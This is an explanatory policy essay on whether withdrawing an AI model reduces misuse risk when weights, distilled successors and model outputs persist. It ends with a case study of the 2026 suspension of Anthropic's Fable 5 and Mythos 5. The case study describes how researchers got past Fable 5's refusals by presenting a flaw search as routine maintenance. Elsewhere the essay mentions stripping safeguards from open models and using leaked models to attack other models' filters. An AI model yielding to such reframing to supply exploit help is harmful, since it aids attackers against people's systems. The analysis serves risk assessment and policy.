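# Does withdrawing an AI model reduce risk when copies, distilled successors and knowledge remain?

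## What withdrawing a model removes and what it leaves behind

An AI model of the kind that powers a chatbot is a very large file of numbers called weights, or parameters. Training sets their values. Anyone who has the file, the right software and a computer with enough memory can then run the model to answer questions, write programs or operate other software. If a developer or government comes to think a model is dangerous, what it can do depends largely on who has the file.

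Developers supply models in two main ways. With hosted access, the provider keeps the model file on servers it controls and runs the model there. People use the model through an app or an API (an interface that lets one program send requests to another), and they receive only its answers. With open weights, the developer publishes the file, so anyone can download it, run it on their own or rented hardware, and alter it. Some companies offer the same model both ways.

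Every request to a hosted model passes through the provider's machines, so the provider can cut off one customer or, within minutes, all of them. A downloaded model runs without its developer's involvement. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), people with a copy can switch off its filters, retrain it to stop refusing requests, and pass it on, all without central monitoring. The paper compares two OpenAI releases. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, in April 2025, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier version. It had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than 3 million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Casper and colleagues grant that ending service can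 make an open model much harder to get, but they know of no reliable way to stop people using and sharing existing copies.

### Withdrawal and recall

A withdrawal ends the supply of a model or access to it, while a recall retrieves or disables copies the developer has already supplied. A carmaker that stops selling a car with faulty brakes has withdrawn it, but needs a recall to deal with the cars already on the road.

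The European Union's AI Act distinguishes recall from withdrawal. The official text on the European Commission's *Article 3* page defines recall as any measure that aims to return an AI system to its provider, take it out of service or disable it once deployers have it. Withdrawal is any measure that aims to keep a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. A copy of *Article 3* with the 2026 amendments marked shows both definitions unchanged.

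Both definitions concern an "AI system", roughly a working application. The Act separately defines a "general-purpose AI model", which can do a wide range of tasks and which other firms can build into their own systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, whose text is consolidated to 27 July 2026, the Commission may, where necessary and appropriate, request a provider of such a model to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". Article 3 does not define withdrawal or recall for models. The natural reading is that the definitions for systems also apply to models, but this is an interpretation.

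Before requesting a measure, the AI Office, the Commission's arm for AI, may open a structured dialogue with the provider. If a provider whose model poses a systemic risk offers commitments to reduce that risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. A provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a requested measure faces a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page.

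For open weights, though, a legal "recall" means less than the word suggests. Each definition depends on a measure's aim, so a recall that retrieves no copies still legally counts as one. The European Commission text also excludes anyone using a system for a personal, non-professional activity from its definition of "deployer". On a literal reading, a recall therefore doesn't cover a hobbyist with a copy at home. The "market" is the Union's, so a provider that closes its download page to European visitors has arguably withdrawn the model while still offering the file everywhere else. The request also goes to the provider, who has no technical control over files on other people's disks. The provider can only delete the download page, ask sharing sites to do the same, and publish a notice asking people to erase their copies.

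A developer can completely withdraw an open-weight model from distribution in an afternoon, but can do little to recall the copies people have already downloaded. For a hosted model, withdrawal and recall are nearly the same, because shutting down the servers ends both supply and use.

The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the EU's guide for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, takes a similar approach. The Code is voluntary, but *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) notes that providers may use it to demonstrate compliance with the Act. Signatories promise that if they find a model's systemic risk unacceptable, or foresee that they soon will, they will hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and reassess the risk before going ahead. They also promise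 to protect the weights against theft until they have published or securely deleted them.

The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* also drops the security duty for any model less capable than one whose weights the public can already download. The reason seems to be that stealing the weaker model would add little to what thieves can get for free. This is a judgement about marginal risk, which is the difference in expected harm between a world with a given model or access route and the same world without it.

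### The range of responses short of shutdown

Withdrawal is the most drastic way a developer can respond when a model proves dangerous after release. In *Deployment corrections*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) argue that testing before release will miss some dangers and that others arise later, when users find new ways to connect a model to tools or to make it act on its own. They sort the possible responses into five classes, drawing on how cybersecurity teams handle incidents.

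| Class of response | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| Limits on users | Blocks particular people or groups, or admits only a vetted list |
| Limits on frequency | Caps the number of prompts, of calls to other software, of end users, or of applications built on the model |
| Limits on capabilities or features | Filters outputs, shortens the text the model can take into account at once, stops customers retraining it, restricts its freedom to act unprompted |
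| Limits on uses | Bans high-stakes applications, offers narrower versions, cuts the model off from tools such as web browsing |
| Shutdown | Takes the model off the market, cuts the power to its servers, destroys it, or bars its return until an independent review approves |

Developers can combine different restrictions on a model. In one hypothetical scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, a company raises its hourly limit on customers' prompts, and people soon use the higher limit to run swarms of automated agents against a small country's government. The company then restores the old limit for everyone except pre-approved customers such as emergency services. Real interventions have mostly been smaller. In February 2024, Zhang and colleagues recount, Google stopped its Gemini model from generating images of people but left the rest of the service running. Some companies have shut models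 down completely. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta pulled Galactica after three days. O'Brien and colleagues note that neither had been available long enough for other businesses to depend on it, and they worry that companies will be more hesitant to withdraw a model built into thousands of products.

"Shutdown" can mean taking a model off the market or destroying its weights. A company that only takes a model off the market normally keeps the weights, which staff can still run and a thief might steal. Destroying them ends that exposure, but the company can then no longer repair the model and bring it back.

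Hosting a model lets the provider shut off everyone's access only as long as it knows where every copy is. O'Brien and colleagues say their scheme covers models that people reach through an interface, and that the restrictions are "largely unenforceable" for open-source models. Publishing a model is the most obvious way to lose control of it, but they name others. An attacker can steal the weights, or reverse-engineer a hosted model by studying its answers, a technique known as model extraction. A business partner may also hold a legitimate copy, so O'Brien and colleagues want contracts that oblige partners to carry out the developer's restrictions.

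Some deployments of open models can still be shut down. Most large-scale use of AI models, whether open or proprietary, runs on computers rented from cloud companies. O'Brien and colleagues therefore treat these companies as a second point of control, able to detect a harmful deployment, identify the customer behind it and shut it down. But someone first has to trace the harm to the right data centre, and cloud companies can't shut down a copy that runs on its owner's own machine.

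### Three things that can remain

A withdrawal is partial, or leaky, if something from the model stays in use afterwards. Copies of the weights may remain, and so may distilled successors, which are other models trained on its outputs. Users may also keep using methods they learned from the model and the programs, designs and documents it made for them. All of these can appear quickly.

Suppose a company launches a model called Tern through an API in the first week of March, and a week later publishes the weights so that researchers and small firms can build on it. Within days thousands of people have the file. Some upload it to other sharing sites, while others post versions compressed to fit on a gaming computer or retrained to stop refusing requests. Such retraining is routine. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have modified specifically to disable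 safeguards.

By the end of March, a rival firm has sent 200,000 questions to Tern's API, saved the answers, and trained a smaller model on the pairs. This is distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. The rival's model has its own name and its own weights, none of them copied from Tern, so it runs just as well when Tern is off.

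In those same weeks a user asks Tern about the software that controls water pumps. Tern finds a flaw in it, writes a program that exploits the flaw, and explains why the program works. The user keeps the program on a laptop, posts it to a forum, and remembers the explanation.

In mid-April, outside testers discover how readily Tern gives this sort of help. The company closes the API and deletes the download page the same evening. New customers can no longer reach the hosted model, and nobody can get the file from the company. The rival can no longer collect answers through the API, although it could put the same questions to a downloaded copy. The man with the pump program still has it, but he has lost a convenient assistant for writing the next version.

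The copies, the distilled model and the pump program each need a different remedy, carried out by different people. Sharing sites can take down copies, and cloud companies can refuse to run them. The distilled model belongs to the rival, so withdrawing it requires a separate decision by the rival or by a regulator dealing with the rival. No measure aimed at any model will affect the pump program, so the maker of the pump software needs to fix the flaw. O'Brien and colleagues make a similar point about a user who obtains the design of a dangerous pathogen from a model and circulates it widely. Containment of that incident has failed, but restricting access may still prevent the next one.

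If the company had never published the weights, copies would have remained outside its control only through theft or a careless partner. The rival and the man with the pump program needed only the API, so a withdrawal can be incomplete even when the developer has kept the weights private. What remains of one model can also weaken the controls on another. In a second scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, people use a leaked model to craft attacks on the filters of a stronger hosted model. The hosted model's developer eventually cuts off even its vetted customers because it fears that intruders will use the leaked model to break into their accounts.

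Tern's users still have tasks they want to do, and a few of them intend harm. Whatever a user turns to when the withdrawn model is gone is a substitute, such as a saved copy of Tern, the rival's model, another company's hosted service, or a textbook and help from a friend. The movement of users to substitutes is displacement. How many users move, and how much they accomplish, depends on friction, meaning the extra money, time, skill and personal risk that the substitute requires compared with the withdrawn model. For a saved copy of Tern, that could mean renting a powerful enough machine, getting unfamiliar software to work, and trusting a file from a stranger. If Tern had been available only through the API, and nobody had stolen or distilled it, some users would have had to wait for an open model to match it, a delay called the open-weight lag.

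Closing the hosted model may remove much of the risk if most people who would misuse it won't bother to find and run a substitute. But if the few people capable of serious harm are the most likely to have kept a copy, closing it may mainly inconvenience honest users and leave the risk about the same.

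## How to count the risk a withdrawal removes

Finding out which of these is closer to the truth requires comparing the harm people would do with and without the hosted model. Researchers have mostly made that comparison for the opposite decision, whether to release a model. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific review that governments launched after a 2023 summit, describes broad agreement on judging open models by their marginal risk, the risk that releasing them adds. The same method works for withdrawals, with some changes.

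### Turning a release framework round

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes six steps for judging how much misuse an open-weight release would add. The steps draw on threat modelling, the computer-security practice of identifying attackers, their resources and their methods before choosing defences. Each step for a release has a counterpart for a withdrawal.

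| Step | Question before a release | Question before a withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Who would misuse the model, with what resources, and how? | Who misuses the hosted model now, or soon would, and how? |
| 2. Existing risk | How much of this harm happens without open models? | How much harm would these people do with no such model? |
| 3. Existing defences | What already limits the harm, such as spam filters or laws? | Which defences belong to the hosted service and would disappear with it? |
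| 4. Marginal risk | How much harm would the release add? | How much harm would stop once people had moved to substitutes? |
| 5. Ease of defence | Can defenders adapt to the new harm? | Can defenders use the time gained, and do they need the model themselves? |
| 6. Uncertainty | Which assumptions does the answer rest on? | How many people will move, and how fast will substitutes improve? |

The third step changes most, because some of the relevant defences are part of the service being withdrawn. Before a release, the defences are external, such as email filters and police forces. A withdrawal also ends the provider's own protections, which include filtering answers, watching for abuse and banning accounts. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that these protections work well, since users have found ways past them, so anyone planning a withdrawal needs to know how much misuse the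 provider was stopping.

Few people had done this kind of analysis in full. Kapoor and colleagues graded seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found six incomplete. They conclude that none of the six showed by itself that open models had increased the risk to society, but not that the six were wrong.

They also assessed the marginal risk of open models in two cases. They judged it low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools, there was no evidence that they had used open models for this, and defenders could use the same models to find and fix flaws first. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open image models let an amateur produce pictures of a particular person, and many of the models run on an ordinary laptop or phone. They therefore thought it was not feasible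 to contain the general models, but feasible to crack down on versions tailored to make such images. Closing a hosted image generator would do little about people who run one at home. If a sharing site removed the tailored versions, some of those people would at least have to do the tailoring themselves.

The answer on software flaws comes from February 2024 and is now dated. The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that find previously unknown flaws, and malicious groups that use AI tools in real cyber operations. Anyone deciding on a withdrawal has to redo the fourth step with current facts.

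### A formula for one group

The six steps lead to a judgement in words. To put numbers on it, suppose *n* people would misuse the model. Each causes an expected harm of *h* per year with the hosted model, *s* with the best substitute, and *b* with neither. "Expected" means averaged over the possible outcomes, so a one-in-a-hundred chance of causing one unit of harm counts as 0.01. After the withdrawal, a share *d* of the group moves to the substitute and the rest give up looking.

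Before the withdrawal, the group's harm is n·h. Afterwards it is:

**n·[d·s + (1−d)·b]**

Subtracting the second amount from the first and rearranging gives the harm that the withdrawal removes:

**n·[(1−d)·(h−b) + d·(h−s)]**

The first term in the bracket comes from people who give up. The second comes from people who switch to a substitute that serves them less well, and it becomes negative if the substitute serves them better.

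*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) breaks the risk of misuse into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. The number of attackers is *n*. Multiplying the other three gives *h*, *s* or *b*, depending on the tools the attacker has. A criminal who makes ten attempts a year, succeeds in 2% of them and does one unit of damage with each success has an *h* of 0.2. If a less effective substitute cuts his success rate to 1.5%, his *s* is 0.15.

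Murray and colleagues first use historical rates and case studies to estimate the harm attackers do with little or no AI, then ask experts how much a model of a given ability would add. Their starting estimate corresponds roughly to *b*. The companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), uses separate scenarios for attackers of different skill, such as low-skilled phishers and more capable criminals who break into small firms and demand a ransom. It compares the case where attackers gain nothing from AI with the case where they all make full use of it. A withdrawal usually leads to something in between, so estimating its effect also requires estimates of *s* and *d*.

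Most of these estimates will rest on expert judgement. To test their reviewers, Murray and colleagues secretly altered three of twelve probabilities before sending them to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. That is encouraging, but it was only one expert judging how likely a cyberattack was to succeed, and guessing how many criminals would switch to another model takes a different skill.

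### A worked example

Suppose three groups would misuse a hosted model. All the numbers below are invented, and the units of harm are arbitrary.

| Group | n | h | s | b | d | Harm before | Harm after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual users | 1,000 | 0.010 | 0.008 | 0.001 | 0.2 | 10 | 2.4 |
| Skilled criminals | 50 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 10 | 7.0 |
| State teams | 2 | 2 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1 | 4 | 3.8 |
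| **Total** | | | | | | **24** | **13.2** |

Of the 1,000 casual users, 200 find a substitute and do 1.6 units of harm. The other 800 give up and do 0.8 units between them, for a total of 2.4. Forty-five of the 50 criminals switch and get somewhat worse results. Both state teams switch and lose very little, because they could do most of their work without any model.

The withdrawal removes 10.8 of the 24 units, or 45%. Casual users account for 7.6 of the units removed, criminals for 3 and state teams for 0.2. Nearly three-quarters of the reduction comes from people who give up, and the rest comes from people who switch to a worse tool.

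The result therefore depends heavily on how many casual users give up. If 90% of them switched instead of 20%, the harm they cause would fall only to 7.3, and the withdrawal would remove a total of 5.9 units, a little over half as much. Bengio and colleagues say that when sharing sites take a model down, many casual misusers face a significant barrier, while motivated ones can still find copies. That supports a low *d* for the casual group and a high one for the criminals, but it doesn't give a value for either.

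The groups also affect one another. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes ordinary users, who run what others have prepared, from skilled developers, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to an AI developer's. A professional team can strip the safeguards from an open model and publish the result, which ordinary users then only have to download. If such a version led 50% of casual users to switch, instead of 20%, the harm they cause after the withdrawal would be 4.5 rather than 2.4. An estimate that considers casual users separately because few of them could modify a model will leave out this effect.

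Substitutes can also be more useful to criminals than the model they replace. A hosted model refuses some requests and its provider closes some accounts, but a downloaded model with its safeguards removed never refuses. Suppose this raises *s* for the criminals from 0.15 to 0.25, which is above their *h* of 0.2. The 45 who switch do 11.25 units of harm and the five who give up do 0.25, so the group's harm rises from 10 to 11.5. Because five criminals give up, *s* has to exceed about 0.217, rather than 0.2, before the withdrawal increases the group's harm.

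Total harm still falls in that case, from 24 to 17.7, but only because so many casual users give up. Withdrawing a model with few casual misusers and many skilled ones could increase total harm.

### The case that withdrawal is symbolic

Someone who thinks a leaky withdrawal achieves nothing could argue as follows:

1. The capability persists. Some copy, successor or rival can still do what the withdrawn model did.
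2. The people who would misuse the capability will obtain it.
3. It will serve them as well as the hosted model did.
4. Lawful users lose a service they value.
5. So harm is unchanged while lawful users lose, and the withdrawal does more damage than good.

When the capability persists, a substitute exists and *s* is above *b*. If everyone who would misuse the substitute obtains it, *d* is 1. If it serves them as well as the withdrawn model did, *s* equals *h*. Harm after the withdrawal is then n·[1·h + 0·b], or n·h, the same as before. The formula leaves out the loss to lawful users because it counts only harm. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in their framework, which has no way to weigh a model's benefits against its risks.

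The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject a premise. Once a model's weights are public, there is little point disputing that the capability persists. But that premise also claims the least, since a substitute may exist and still be hard to find or much less useful. The argument also requires that, in every group that does much of the harm, all misusers switch and lose nothing by switching. Small shortfalls in either claim add up. If 90% of a group switch to a substitute that is 90% as useful, and the rest do no harm, the group's harm falls by 19%.

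In the example, the argument fails for casual users, most of whom don't switch. It is stronger for the criminals, 90% of whom switch to a tool three-quarters as useful. It comes closest to holding for the state teams, but they each do 2 units of harm with the hosted model and 1.8 without it, so the model mattered little to them anyway. A withdrawal can have little effect because the model never added much, or because it added a great deal and the capability has already spread. Only in the second case was the earlier decision to release the model, or the failure to protect it, a serious mistake.

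A substitute that serves criminals as well as the hosted model did will probably serve many lawful users too, and they will lose little from the withdrawal. The withdrawal is both useless and costly only if the substitute suits criminals better than it suits lawful users. Sometimes it will, because a hospital may need a contract, a service guarantee and technical support, while a fraudster needs none of these.

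A withdrawal that removes a small percentage of a very large harm may do more good than one that removes most of a minor harm. This matters because a defender of the argument might say that a few capable attackers could do far more damage than all casual users together. Suppose each state team's three harm figures were a hundred times larger, as they might be for teams able to shut down power grids. Total harm would then fall by only 7%, from 420 units to 389.4. But that drop of 30.6 units is almost three times as large as the 10.8 in the original example, and state teams account for 20 of those units. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating changes in risk in absolute terms for this reason, and observes that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

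### When each provider counts only its own part

Even an accurate estimate for one provider can mislead, because *s* depends on what the other providers do. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in marginal risk from successive releases can compound into a large increase in total risk, even if each looks acceptable alone. Ten releases that each raise the risk by 5% raise it by 63% altogether. Small reductions from successive withdrawals compound too, but each provider can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would change little, and so all of them can leave their models running.

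Suppose four companies offer equally capable hosted models, and the 1,000 casual misusers divide evenly among them. If one company withdraws its model, its 250 misusers switch to the other three. In the formula, *d* is 1, *s* equals *h*, and the group's harm stays at 10. Harm also stays at 10 when a second and a third company withdraw. When the fourth withdraws, the misusers are left with only the downloadable substitute in the table, and harm drops to 2.4. Measured one at a time, the first three withdrawals remove no harm and the last removes 7.6 units, although all four companies did the same thing. In practice, a few users would give up at each stage, so the early withdrawals would reduce harm slightly.

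A comment on *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar calculation for a danger that comes from AI itself rather than from its users. The commenter imagines three developers, each with an 80% chance of building a system able to kill everyone and a 10% chance of making such a system safe. The first to build one decides the outcome. The chance of catastrophe is 89.28% with three developers and 86.4% with two, so one developer dropping out removes 2.88 percentage points of risk. If all three drop out, they remove the full 89.28 points, so the effect of one departure can be a poor guide to the effect of several. The commenter gave these numbers to correct the post's rough assumption that one developer's share of the risk is the total divided by the number of developers.

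Much of the disagreement about marginal risk comes from the choice of baseline. Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, contrast a baseline without modern AI systems with one that includes the most dangerous models already available. They find that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which baseline they use. For a skilled criminal in the example, the hosted model adds 0.15 units of harm compared with having no model (*h* minus *b*), but only 0.05 compared with the best substitute (*h* minus *s*). A company could honestly report either figure. If every company reports the smaller one, each model can look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable.

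*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) compares this practice with a European transport rule that requires a new system to introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. But an AI developer that allows itself a small increase in risk over current models, and then treats the result as the new baseline, can repeat the step indefinitely.

In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found comparisons with competitors in at least six of the thirteen company safety policies published by October 2025, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. OpenAI's policy allowed it to relax its safeguards if another developer released a similarly dangerous model without comparable protections, provided that this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Williams and colleagues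 doubt that companies can verify such a condition, since they know little about each other's models and safeguards. They also find it hard to imagine a regulator relaxing a safety rule for one airline because a competitor had killed more passengers.

Two of their objections imply that one company's withdrawal is more useful than its own figures might indicate. First, some harms grow with the number of people a model reaches. If a chatbot gives dangerous health advice, withdrawing it protects all its users except those who move to an equally dangerous rival. Second, people can combine models with different strengths to do things neither model could do alone, so removing one of a pair may prevent more harm than a comparison of the two would suggest.

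Even so, companies' expectations of one another can stop any of them from withdrawing a model. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes companies that behave recklessly partly because each assumes its competitors will. A company that expects its rivals to keep their models running will calculate that withdrawing its own would achieve almost nothing, and its rivals will reason the same way. A company could offer to withdraw its model if the others withdrew theirs, and a regulator with authority over all of them could estimate the combined effect of their withdrawals and act on it.

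Joint withdrawal can reduce harm only so far, because it removes hosted models but leaves published ones available. When all four companies in the example withdraw, casual users still do 2.4 units of harm, compared with the 1 unit they would do with no model at all. A better or easier-to-use open model would raise that figure, and no later agreement among hosted providers could lower it again. For that reason, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns developers against justifying each open-weight release by comparing it with the previous one.

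A fixed limit on total risk would make it harder for companies to justify a risk by saying it adds little. Ziosi and colleagues cite the British nuclear industry, in which a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. If regulators set a limit of 5 units for the casual group in the example, no single company could meet it by withdrawing, but all four together could. However, Williams and colleagues note that the absolute risk of an AI model is hard to quantify because catastrophes are rare and depend on circumstances, which is a large part of why companies turned to marginal risk.

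## The 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5 and the models that could do the same

In June 2026 a US government order led Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, to switch off its two newest models worldwide. Anthropic then tested whether other models could do what had alarmed officials. The results are evidence about substitutes for a withdrawn model, but they come from a company that wanted its product back on sale.

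### Three days on the market

Anthropic released two hosted models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both ran on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of partners in a programme called Project Glasswing could use it, for defensive security work.

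Two days later Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors. Herrera and Nolan report in *The week that changed AI* (2026) that Jassy also worried about the hacking abilities of other companies' leading models. At least five other companies also called senior officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

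Accounts of the next day, 12 June, conflict. The Wall Street Journal, as relayed in Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*, reported that officials spent nearly 24 hours urging Anthropic to remove the model voluntarily. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the company got a call at 1 p.m. that gave it 90 minutes to take both models down but no details of the threat. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

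The order was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposing export controls. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to either model, as the law firm Mayer Brown explains in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The rule covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including American customers, whom the order did not restrict. Its other models, including the less powerful Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

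Lutnick lifted the controls in two stages. On 26 June he let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again but kept the restrictions on Fable 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, citing an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. By then Anthropic had added a new safeguard and, DW reports, agreed to work with the government on security. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after it went offline.

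### How other models did on the same tasks

Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read Amazon's research paper at Anthropic's request, describes the experiment in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave Fable 5, Mythos and Opus open-source programs with publicly listed flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused a direct request to look for security problems but cooperated when the researchers presented the job as ordinary maintenance. They then turned its output into scripts for testing the repairs, working by hand over several steps. A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same approach to look for weaknesses. Anthropic says that in one case Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

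Anthropic says that many less capable models could find the same flaws, and names its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It also says that every model it tested on the single exploit produced the same demonstration as Fable 5. It lists eight, down to Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model built for speed and low cost.

Kimi K2.7 is the most important of these models because, if Anthropic's results are right, anyone with a copy could still have got from it what Amazon's researchers got from Fable 5, even if the government had ordered every American company to shut down every model. For someone who wanted only that, the harm possible with the best substitute (*s*) was about the same as with Fable 5 (*h*). Switching also took almost no effort, because Opus 4.8 was still available from Anthropic. The suspension can therefore have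 removed hardly any risk of this kind.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result, and its post leaves out two important details, the number of attempts each model needed and how much help the testers provided. A model that finds a flaw every time would be more useful to a criminal than one that finds it once in fifty tries, even though both "could" find it.

Many of the flaws in the test were already on public lists, where an attacker could read about them without any model, so Amazon's finding is less alarming. The comparison is also less informative, because a weaker model may do well on flaws that people have already described but badly on ones that nobody has noticed. The planted flaws are a better test, but Anthropic doesn't report results for them separately.

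Moussouris comes closest to an independent check. She believed she was the only outside expert to have read Amazon's paper, and she agrees with Anthropic that every capable model can do this sort of work. She also sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. But she reports no tests of her own in her post, and Anthropic chose her as a reviewer.

About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the controls. They said GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models and Kimi offered similar abilities, according to SC Media. The signatories work with such models, so their opinion carries some weight, though Moussouris says the colleagues who signed with her hadn't read the paper. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that he had used a weaker Claude model to carry out a complete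 ransomware attack on a machine in a demonstration. None of this evidence replicates Anthropic's comparison, but all of it supports the same conclusion, and the government has not published a test of its own in response.

### What officials feared

Lutnick's letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted at the time that officials had published neither the order nor its legal basis.

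Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, gave the fullest on-the-record statement when he appeared before a congressional committee in July. He denied that a phone call had prompted the order and said it was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the ...", S&P Global (2026) reports. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body elsewhere in the department, but described no findings.

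Unnamed officials were more specific, arguing on 12 June that the jailbreak unlocked dangerous hacking abilities, according to Herrera and Nolan. If they meant the abilities in Amazon's report, Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that they were wrong, since those abilities were available almost everywhere. But one official gave Axios a different reason for singling out Anthropic, saying that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set.

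That is a claim about the underlying model, and the evidence for it is much better. According to *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026), Mythos could find several flaws and combine them into a whole attack without human help. It was also the first model to complete both of the UK AI Security Institute's simated networks for testing hacking ability. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. The open letter disputes this, calling such models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at it. Still, being the first to complete a whole simulated attack is a stronger sign of a lead than any of the tasks in Amazon's report. In June 2026, a criminal who wanted that ability had few substitutes for Mythos, and perhaps none.

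### Two questions about one model

Anthropic and the government could each have been right, because Anthropic was defending Fable 5 as the public could use it, while the official who spoke to Axios was describing the underlying model.

A small formula connects the two. Let *m* be the yearly harm a person could do with the underlying model and no safeguards, and *p* the chance that this person gets past Fable 5's safeguards to its full abilities. Someone who fails falls back on the best substitute and does harm *s*. The expected harm with Fable 5 available is then:

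**h = p·m + (1−p)·s**

Subtracting *s* gives the harm that Fable 5 adds:

**h − s = p·(m − s)**

So the marginal risk is the chance of a successful jailbreak multiplied by the gap between the underlying model and its nearest substitute. This is a simplification because it treats a jailbreak as all or nothing and ignores the chance that Anthropic catches the attacker.

For the tasks in Amazon's report, *p* was high because the jailbreak worked, but *m* − *s* was close to zero, so their product was too. For complete, automated attacks, the gap was large, so the added harm depends heavily on *p*. As an invented example, suppose a skilled criminal would do 0.15 units of harm a year with the best substitute and 0.65 with an unguarded Mythos. If he has a 1% chance of breaking Fable 5's safeguards, the model raises his expected harm by 0.005 units, or about 3%. At 20%, it raises it by 0.1 units,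 or about two-thirds.

Anthropic had some evidence that *p* was low. Before the launch, the US government, the UK institute and private testers spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None of them found a universal jailbreak, one that opens up a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards before and after the repair and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI's opinion would be stronger evidence if CAISI had published it. Anthropic concedes in the same statement that someone will probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. *p* could therefore be low in June and higher by December, although the gap may also have narrowed by then as other models improve.

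Amazon's result is weak evidence about *p*. It showed that the safeguards could fail, which Anthropic had never denied, but not that they failed where failure would matter. A cautious official could reasonably take it as a bad sign three days after launch. Anthropic's comparison can't settle that worry, because testing Haiku on a simple exploit doesn't measure how hard it is to reach Mythos's strongest abilities.

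Officials were also worried about who was using Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. Mayer Brown notes that the letter's legal grounds included the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the government had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos and that Anthropic later added about 50 more. The Post also reported that officials suspected one of the additions, a South Korean telecommunications company, of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said it had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. According to the Post, the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out.

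For Mythos 5, *p* is the chance that access passes from an approved partner to someone hostile, and comparing jailbroken models does not help estimate it. The order in which the models were restored fits this second worry, since officials first released the version with fewer safeguards to organisations they had approved and kept the better-guarded public version offline for another four days. Financial Express also cites a report by the news site Semafor that the government suspected a China-linked group had already used Amazon's jailbreak. It is unclear what evidence officials had, and Anthropic disputed the suggestion.

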